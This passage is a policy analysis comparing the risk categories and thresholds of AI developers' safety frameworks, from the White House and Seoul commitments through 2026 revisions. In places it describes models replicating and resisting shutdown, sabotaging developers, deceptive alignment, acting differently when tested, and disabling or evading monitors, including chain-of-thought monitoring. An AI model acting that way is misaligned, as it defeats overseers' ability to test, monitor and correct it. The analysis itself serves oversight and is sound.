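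OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. The framework also required stronger security for any model that scored high before safeguards. On paper, a high score for persuasion could delay a release just as a high score for biological weapons could. In one of the framework's two worked scenarios, a new model scores high for persuasion, and OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards lower the score.

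### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on May 17, 2024, and the company planned to discuss it at a summit in Seoul the next week, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported. The framework covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. For each of these domains, DeepMind looked for the main ways a model could cause severe harm and worked out the minimum abilities it would need. It called the results "critical capability levels" and started with seven:

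- **Autonomy:** a model can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity:** a model significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats.
- **Biosecurity:** a model significantly helps someone with a PhD or more develop new threats that could cause a severe incident.
- **Cybersecurity:** a model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations.
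- **Cybersecurity:** a model enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.
- **Machine learning R&D:** a model could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms.
- **Machine learning R&D:** a model could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

DeepMind was the first of the three companies to make AI R&D automation a separate category. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that such automation could spread other dangerous capabilities or cause AI to advance at an unmanageable pace. DeepMind left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, though it already tested for them and considered them candidates for a later version.

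Persuasion was also missing from the framework, and DeepMind did not say why. The company knew of the idea. A year earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had listed persuasion among its nine dangerous capabilities. One of that paper's two lead authors, Sebastian Farquhar, helped develop the framework, and the other, Toby Shevlane, is thanked in it.

DeepMind said it chose the four domains because preliminary research had found them the most likely to pose severe risks. But it described analyses of only these four and gave no account of the domains it had rejected. The research can therefore show why each of the four is dangerous, but not why DeepMind left out others.

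DeepMind's commitments were also looser than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. If a model reached the threshold on the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or deployment, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It had not yet decided which safeguards each capability level required, and it did not expect to have the framework running until early 2025.

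### What the shared labels hide

If a model had passed Anthropic's autonomy tests but known nothing useful about weapons, Anthropic would have put the whole model at level 3. Even so, experts would have had to probe it for CBRN and cyber misuse before release. OpenAI would have raised only the model's autonomy score and could have designed safeguards for that ability alone. The difference was smaller in practice, because one High score was enough to hold up an OpenAI release.

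The companies disagreed more about where to set the threshold for autonomy. OpenAI rated a model that could rent a server and complete a freelance job only Medium, so it could release the model. At Anthropic, similar skills might have put a model at level 3, because passing half of the autonomy tasks counted as an early sign of replication. DeepMind's lowest threshold was a model that could pay for and run copies of itself. The same model could therefore have faced strict controls at Anthropic and none at the other two companies, although all three tracked autonomy.

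DeepMind also defined autonomy as a misuse risk, in which bad actors release a capable agent. ARC had started testing whether models could replicate themselves because a model might seek resources and resist shutdown without anyone telling it to, and Anthropic kept that possibility in its policy. DeepMind covered the same capability but left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people, for a future version of its policy.

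The companies also had different reasons for tracking AI R&D automation. OpenAI feared a runaway process inside a single AI system. Anthropic's guess at level 4 concerned thieves or hostile developers who would use a stolen model to build more dangerous ones. DeepMind's published reasons included both the spread of powerful systems and their rapid growth. Strong protection against theft would help a lot against the danger Anthropic described but much less against the one OpenAI described.

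In biology, the companies agreed more closely on the threat but used different baselines. DeepMind asked whether a model helped a non-expert more than "other means" would, but didn't say whether those included rival chatbots. Anthropic explicitly excluded other companies' models, because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous release by pointing to the previous one. If DeepMind's baseline did include rival models, its threshold would become harder to reach every time a competitor released a better one.

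The cyber thresholds differed in the opposite direction. DeepMind's lower bar was automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, while OpenAI's High level generally required success against well-defended targets. Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold. These differences matter when judging how far the companies agreed, because two companies can choose the same four headings much more easily than the same thresholds.

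### Who named what first

Lined up by publication date, the main categories look like this:

| Category | Earlier research or testing | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | March 2023, GPT-4 system card | September 19, 2023, as CBRN | October 26, 2023, as CBRN | May 17, 2024, biology only | July 21, 2023, White House commitments |
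| Cyber offence | March 2023, GPT-4 system card | September 19, 2023 | October 26, 2023 | May 17, 2024 | July 21, 2023, White House commitments |
| Autonomous replication | March 2023, ARC's test of GPT-4 | September 19, 2023 | October 26, 2023; part of model autonomy from December 18 | May 17, 2024, as autonomy | July 21, 2023, White House commitments |
| Persuasion | March 2023, GPT-4 system card, as influence operations | Not included | October 26, 2023 | Not included | October 27, 2023, UK Government, as deception and manipulation |
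| AI R&D automation | May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues | September 19, 2023, only as a guess at level 4 | December 18, 2023, inside model autonomy | May 17, 2024, as its own domain | Not in the British list, the US definition or the Bletchley Declaration |

Anthropic can't have copied its categories from another company's framework, because none existed yet. The published versions of the British list and the American order also came out too late to have prompted Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's October list.

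But publication dates are a poor guide to where an idea came from. ARC Evals published its proposal a week after the Anthropic policy it had inspired, so the dates alone would suggest that ARC Evals had copied Anthropic. Drafts of the British paper or the American order may also have circulated before publication. Nor do the dates show what companies and officials told each other in private.

OpenAI and DeepMind both knew about the earlier work. OpenAI praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' post. DeepMind cited the British paper, ARC Evals, Anthropic and OpenAI in its first footnote, and thanked METR for its expertise. This is good evidence that they borrowed the general method of setting thresholds and preparing responses. Neither company cited a predecessor as its reason for choosing a particular category, and both changed the lists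 they had read. OpenAI added persuasion, and DeepMind left it out, narrowed CBRN to biology and made AI research a separate category.

All three frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomous replication, the three dangers they have in common with the White House commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed. The frameworks differ most on persuasion and AI R&D automation, which the commitments left out.

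One would not have predicted this split from the evidence about models at the time, since GPT-4's testers had found the model more impressive at propaganda than at hacking. Five categories are too few to prove that the commitments caused the overlap. The companies had also helped bring about the commitments, so the White House list may partly have reflected what they already wanted to test.

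## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed, May 2024 to 2025

At a summit that Britain and South Korea co-chaired in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to have a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among them and had already published theirs; Google DeepMind had done so four days earlier. By March 2025, nine other developers had published frameworks too, including a chipmaker, an online retailer, a South Korean internet company and a coding start-up. These nine had less in common than the first three, so it is more surprising that most of them chose to track the same risks.

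### What the companies promised

The sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The full text of their promise is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy kept by an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to:

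- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how it had chosen the thresholds, with specific examples of intolerable situations
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds
- say what it would do if a model reached one

If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

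The commitments name no categories of risk and do not define "severe risks". They don't mention weapons or self-copying models, and cybersecurity comes up only in the companies' promise to protect their own unreleased models from theft. The companies also promised to red-team for "severe and novel threats" and to prioritise research on "societal risks", without saying which ones. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the deal as a promise to write responsible scaling policies. It described the omission of scheming (a model secretly working against its developers), alignment and control as regrettable.

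The companies could also choose whether to base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. A company could therefore keep its promise without setting any capability thresholds.

Seven of the companies had signed a list of dangers at the White House ten months earlier, but the Seoul commitments contained no such list. The later frameworks must therefore have another reason for agreeing than the companies keeping a promise made in Seoul. By May 2024, companies that had not yet written a framework could draw on the British government's catalogue of safety practices, the American executive order and three finished frameworks.

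### What the ministers named

Governments were more specific. On May 22, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement (reproduced in full in Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval.

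ARC Evals had used that last phrase in August 2023 to describe its tests of language-model agents. Nine months later, ministers from Chile, Kenya and Ukraine signed a statement that included it. The signatories also planned to work with companies and academics on shared thresholds for severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* called this the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together. China attended the summit but did not sign.

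The ministers' statement is an unlikely source for the companies' risk categories, though it may have reinforced the biological one. It does not mention AI R&D automation or name cyberattacks as a severe risk, and it mentions manipulation only as a way for a model to escape oversight, rather than to sway voters. Frameworks based on it would cover weapons and loss of control and leave out hacking. But of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, ten cover cyber offence, and only four have loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication among their main categories.

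### Nine more frameworks

METR's 2024 survey compared the three original frameworks and mentioned Magic's in a footnote. The March 2025 edition lists twelve, so most of the new frameworks seem to have appeared in the months around the Paris deadline. The table gives the most precise date available for each framework and the dangers that METR recorded in December 2025.

| Developer | Framework | Published | Dangers covered |
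|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 17, 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | Cyber offence, AI R&D automation, autonomous replication, possibly biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 10, 2025; revised August 20, 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
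| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Biological threats, cyber offence |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, advanced autonomy including AI R&D automation |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, AI R&D automation |
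| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination |

The frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, which builds AI for writing software, stayed closest to those of the first three companies. Magic's covers the same four dangers that DeepMind chose in May 2024. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical, the scale OpenAI introduced in December 2023. Microsoft's highest autonomy level is a model that could automate all of AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which is almost exactly DeepMind's highest threshold for machine learning research. Microsoft is unlikely to have arrived at both the scale and the threshold independently.

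Amazon tracks AI R&D automation for a narrower reason than OpenAI, which fears a runaway intelligence explosion. Amazon worries that automated research could speed up the development of models that are more dangerous in its other two categories, weapons and hacking. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of such models.

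#### Biology: a shared threat model

The agreement on biological weapons goes deeper than the label. Magic, Meta and Microsoft all worry about two kinds of attacker, someone with limited skills who makes a known weapon and an expert who makes a new or worse one. OpenAI and DeepMind had already divided the danger this way. The companies differ mainly on how unskilled the first attacker is:

- **G42**, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a person with only introductory biology experience.
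- **Amazon** describes someone who is not an expert in the subject but could, with the model's help, "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon.
- **Microsoft** describes someone with a science or engineering education at its High level, and a low-skilled attacker at Critical.
- **Meta** describes small groups with low or moderate skills who can carry out complex laboratory work.
- **Magic** describes a non-expert who can make a virus or other agent capable of causing a pandemic.

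A model that helps a biology student make a known toxin could meet Microsoft's High threshold but fall well short of Magic's, which applies only to pandemic agents.

#### Cyber offence: one label, several fears

The cyber thresholds have much less in common. Magic's applies if a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding previously unknown software flaws or for breaking into critical infrastructure. It also applies if a model gives a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure after three months' work with $1 million of computing power. Amazon's applies if a model lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. G42's includes automated attacks on unsecured targets if the attacks could cause critical damage.

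Meta's cyber category ranges from breaking into a well-protected corporate network to running scams. Its example of a scam is "pig butchering", in which a criminal spends weeks or months gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. A model that automated this would need to be persuasive as well as technically skilled. Meta has no persuasion category, but its cyber category covers part of what other companies call persuasion.

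#### Thresholds that don't measure ability

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different route. Its first version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company promised an update within three months. The revised framework, xAI (2025), is dated August 20, about three months after that promise ran out.

xAI worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. A model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. This measures whether the model refuses, so a model could know how to make a weapon and pass. For loss of control, the model has to lie less than half the time on a benchmark that puts it under pressure to be dishonest. Honesty is relevant to whether people can control a system, but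 a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly reassuring. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusals because outside testers had found it less skilled than a human professional.

All three approaches fit the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds in terms of safeguards. Because the approaches differ, xAI's entry in a table of shared categories is a weaker sign of agreement than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

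### Counting the agreement

METR's comparison is the best basis for a count because it sets out all twelve frameworks side by side and quotes the relevant passages. The count still depends on the rule used, so the table below applies two. The middle column includes a danger if METR's table lists it, as a category or as an example within one. The right-hand column includes it only if the quoted passages describe a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards.

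| Danger | Frameworks that name it | Frameworks with a capability threshold for it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11: all except Cohere | 8: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Cyber offence | 10: all except Cohere and Naver | 7: Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| AI R&D automation | 6: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6: the same companies |
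| Loss of control or misalignment | 3: Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI | 1: Google DeepMind |
| Persuasion | 2: Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | 1: Google DeepMind |
| Discrimination | 2: Cohere, NVIDIA | 0 |
| Autonomous replication | 1: Magic | 1: Magic |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1: Cohere | 0 |

METR counts nine frameworks as having capability thresholds. The right-hand column excludes the ninth, xAI's, because its thresholds measure refusals and honesty. Some of the other thresholds are tentative. DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and its misalignment levels illustrative, and Magic also calls its capability levels illustrative.

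Anthropic is missing from the right-hand column for cyber offence because the May 2025 version of its policy, which METR examined, still had no threshold for it. Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards were unclear, and that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. It promised to keep testing in the meantime.

The relative standing of AI R&D automation changes most under the stricter rule, which counts only frameworks that set a threshold for a risk. Six frameworks named AI R&D automation, compared with ten for cyber offence. All six also said how capable a model would have to be before the company acted, while only seven did so for cyber offence. Three companies named biological or chemical weapons without setting such a threshold.

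One reason may be that a company gained little by mentioning AI R&D automation unless it took the danger seriously. The White House commitments did not cover it, and the Seoul ministers had not asked about it. METR notes that an American national security memorandum of October 2024 required the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, so Amazon and Microsoft may also have been responding to the government. But OpenAI and DeepMind had set thresholds for AI R&D automation months before the memorandum.

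Autonomous replication did not remain a standard tracked category, even though governments had named it twice, at the White House and in Seoul, and all three early frameworks had covered it. By December 2025 only Magic still listed it among its main threats. OpenAI had made it a research category without a threshold, and some other frameworks covered part of the idea under different headings, such as Microsoft's advanced autonomy or xAI's loss of control.

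Having a threshold is also a low standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Naver and Cohere

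Naver is in the count for biological or chemical weapons only because of an example, and without it the count falls to ten. In its original framework, Naver (2024) divided the dangers of AI into loss of control, which it defined as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, for which its example was the development of biochemical weapons. Naver set no threshold for such weapons and described no test for them. It said only that it would restrict systems with special uses to authorised people, or put guardrails around them.

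Naver also planned to assess its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, and suggested using computing power as an indicator of performance. DeepMind had chosen a sixfold increase in effective compute as its own trigger exactly one month earlier. Naver very likely borrowed the figure, since nothing about its business obviously calls for the number six. It did not also borrow DeepMind's risk categories, since its framework omits cybersecurity and AI research.

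Cohere is harder to classify. It sells AI to businesses, and METR notes that its framework focuses on risks to those customers. The framework lists malware and child sexual exploitation under malicious use, and illegal discrimination and insecure code under harmful outputs. Leaving Cohere out of the cyber total, which keeps it at ten, seems fairer because the other frameworks address models that make cyberattacks far more powerful or far more common, and nothing METR quotes from Cohere describes such a change. Insecure code is even less relevant than malware, since it harms the customer who asked for it and doesn't require an attacker to have used the model. Still, malware is a tool for cyberattacks, so a count of eleven would also be reasonable.

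Cohere's list also shows that a harm can be severe without being catastrophic. People were already using AI to produce sexual images of children, and a company that makes image or text generators could well judge this the worst thing its product might do. Most frameworks leave it out because they cover only sudden disasters on a very large scale, a restriction that strongly influences which categories they include. Companies generally deal with other abuse under separate policies.

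The White House commitments had listed bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and two of the twelve frameworks kept discrimination. NVIDIA's framework lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale", an attempt to fit a familiar social harm into a document about severe risks. NVIDIA makes the relevant categories depend on what a model can do, what it is for and how autonomously it works, so a model for one industry need not face the same checks as a general chatbot.

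Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA each published something in response to the Seoul commitments, and may have satisfied them, without copying the usual list of risks. According to METR, none of the three has capability thresholds. The companies that did set thresholds agree much more closely on which risks to track. Setting thresholds may have led them to choose dangers for which tests already existed, or they may simply have read the earlier frameworks most carefully.

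### The signatories that published nothing

Four companies joined the original sixteen signatories. The UK government last added names to its official list on February 7, 2025. The four appear to be Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, because these are the only companies in METR's lists that were not among the original sixteen.

Twelve of the twenty published frameworks that METR included in its comparison. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing as of late 2025:

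- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- the Technology Innovation Institute, in Abu Dhabi
- Zhipu AI

The remaining two are borderline. IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR included neither in the twelve.

A count of published frameworks measures agreement only among the companies that published one. The twelve include no Chinese developer and no company based in continental Europe. Three of the six missing companies are Chinese, and Mistral is also missing. Their frameworks might have used the same categories, or might have looked more like Cohere's and Naver's. The commitments also applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, so a signatory that had fallen behind could argue that it had nothing to report.

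Bengio and colleagues also counted twelve companies, but theirs were those that published or updated a framework in 2025. The two groups probably differ, because METR's index shows no updates to Magic's and Naver's 2024 documents. Bengio and colleagues described the growth in frameworks as an expansion of industry commitments, and noted that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

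### Replacements in 2026

The version of Meta's framework in METR's comparison dates from July 14, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Meta replaced it in 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the chemical, biological and cyber categories and adds a section on loss of control.

Meta takes an unusual approach to loss of control. It examines how the controls people have now could fail, rather than trying to list the catastrophes an uncontrolled system might cause, since many of them are impossible to foresee. Developers could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release, either because AI research speeds up so much that new abilities outpace the tests or because a model behaves differently when it detects a test. They could also lose the ability to monitor a model in use if it disables its monitors or learns to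 avoid them.

AI R&D automation has become part of Meta's loss of control category. In the older framework, Meta mentioned it only as something that might increase a model's other abilities. Meta now gives it a threat scenario of its own and names the ability to consistently do an AI researcher's work as a warning sign.

Meta's new framework also sets four conditions for including a danger. They are nearly identical to OpenAI's five criteria of 2025, except that Meta has no separate condition for measurability and instead requires a causal path that it can simulate. Companies that apply nearly the same conditions will tend to produce similar lists, even if each does its own threat modelling. Both will usually exclude slow harms, such as a gradual decline in the quality of public debate, because each requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

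Meta's newer framework has stricter risk ratings but a looser response to them. Under the older framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model rates High if it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is an easier threshold to meet. Meta had also promised to stop developing a critical model if it could not mitigate the risks. It now says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself decides.

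Naver moved in the other direction with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on July 7, which does not name loss of control or biochemical weapons. It sorts risks by who might suffer (users, other members of society, or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or freedom from unjust discrimination). Weapons would presumably fall under life and physical safety, but Naver does not say so. The company explained that it now builds services from several models, some made by others, and that the same model can carry different risks in different services. It also pointed to South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that Naver presented the new version at a forum on AI safety in Seoul.

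xAI added a category. Its framework of December 31, 2025, xAI (2025), still covered malicious use and loss of control. The next version, xAI (2026), dated June 30, also includes harmful manipulation and cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, as METR's *Published company policies* shows.

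The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

If the new documents from Meta, Naver and xAI replaced the old ones in METR's table and the other nine entries stayed the same, the number of frameworks covering biological or chemical weapons would fall from eleven to ten. The number would rise from six to seven for AI R&D automation and from two to three for persuasion. It would stay at three for loss of control, with Meta's framework added and Naver's removed.

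## From autonomous replication to automated AI research, 2024 to 2026

By December 2025 autonomous replication had almost disappeared from developers' main lists, while AI R&D automation had spread to six companies. These changes are connected because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each started with a category for models that act and spread on their own, then devoted most of it to models that do AI research.

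### Anthropic: from a rogue copy to a saboteur on the staff

The most detailed test in the first safety framework, Anthropic's 2023 policy, was a set of autonomy tasks. A model that passed half of them would have moved up a safety level. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which required only further testing and faster work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had wanted a placeholder threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and it had since decided that the skills it was testing for didn't call for the stricter standard. Outsiders have to take this new judgement on trust, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the changelog why a model with those skills is less dangerous than it had thought.

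The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that such models could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to find and deal with new risks. It also thought that a model's ability to advance AI development might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

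In a small revision in May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard for these models need not protect against sophisticated insiders. This was partly because the danger at AI R&D-4, that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model. In 2023, Anthropic's tentative threshold for AI research had concerned thieves who would use a stolen model to build more dangerous ones. The concern was now the model's own behaviour, as it had been for the replication threshold, but this time the model was a trusted research assistant rather than a rogue copy on a rented server.

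On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two numbered thresholds with two separate categories. Anthropic first called one of them "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and now calls it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic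 expects the category to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

The other category is automated R&D. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used this definition for AI R&D-5, so the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, disappeared. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed AI R&D-4, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the higher threshold, but does not commit to making one itself.

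Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was losing confidence that its models were below it. The timing looks bad, but there is a reasonable defence. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The misalignment category also requires only "moderate" autonomy, so it can apply to models that are far from replacing a researcher. But Anthropic promises mostly disclosure for those models. It will describe their abilities, their behaviour and its own monitoring in regular Risk Reports.

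### What doubling the pace of progress means

Anthropic has rewritten its test for automated R&D twice since February. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, there are two ways to meet it:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

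Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, giving 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute. This progress compounds, so two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Automated researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chips and data centres. If computing power in Anthropic's example still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three ordinary years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so automation would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of AI progress overall, though Anthropic doesn't state this. The threes are only examples, but whenever part of the progress comes from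 hardware that isn't improving faster than usual, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does.

It also helps explain a clarification Anthropic made in April 2026. Readers had noticed that the wording of version 3.0 could refer either to overall AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant overall progress. Researchers who get twice as much done may produce much less than twice the progress, for instance if their experiments still have to wait for computers.

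Under version 3.4, the pace of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose the easy improvements have run out and effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, but automated researchers bring it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, fitting two years of growth into one, but this would not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same speed. The threshold is meant to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", though Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

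This leaves a gap because AI could do most of the research at Anthropic without doubling the past rate of progress. Only the replacement test would then apply, and it requires models that can replace everyone doing that research.

As written, the category covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, because very fast progress in these fields could upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research because models are probably good at it, it is easier to assess than other fields, and faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Ease of testing was also one of Anthropic's reasons for choosing its original list in 2023.

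### OpenAI: splitting model autonomy

OpenAI's "model autonomy" category had covered both a model that escapes and a model that does AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) split the category up, so that AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy" became research categories. OpenAI explained that self-improvement was a distinct risk because a rapid acceleration in AI would be hard to track and might have irreversible consequences, and that it needed different tests. The threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough for tracking.

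Outside testers had been measuring steps towards replication since GPT-4, before AI R&D automation had a test, but their tests did not require a threat model. ARC could check whether a model was able to copy itself without anyone having shown how the copies would go on to kill thousands of people, which is the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework requires.

OpenAI also defines replication so narrowly that little falls under it. The model must survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that hacked into servers to run its copies would therefore seem to belong under cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI may respond to it by requiring a report on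 safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in a tracked category.

For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace.

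Five times the pace is a much more extreme standard than Anthropic's doubling. On the baseline in Anthropic's example, a year at that pace would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the High threshold for self-improvement low enough, arguing that models below it are not frightening in this respect. The gap between High and Critical is a greater problem, because a model that doubled the pace of AI progress would fall within it, and the only response the framework specifies for a High model in this category is stronger security.

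OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment itself, but in August 2026 the fear of losing control of AI affected its policy through cybersecurity. As part of its slowdown over Astra and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. It also said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. It was still using the April 2025 version of that framework when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

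### Google DeepMind: from autonomy to misalignment

DeepMind's 2024 framework had separate domains for machine learning R&D and autonomy, and it treated autonomy as a form of misuse. Version 2.0, published on February 4, 2025, dropped the autonomy domain and added "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). With this change, the threat came from the model itself rather than from people misusing it.

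DeepMind set two levels for this. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. For this level, DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model reaches the second level when that monitor is no longer enough, and DeepMind was still researching what to do then. When it announced the change, Google DeepMind (2025) said it did not know how likely such abilities were to arise but thought the field should prepare for them.

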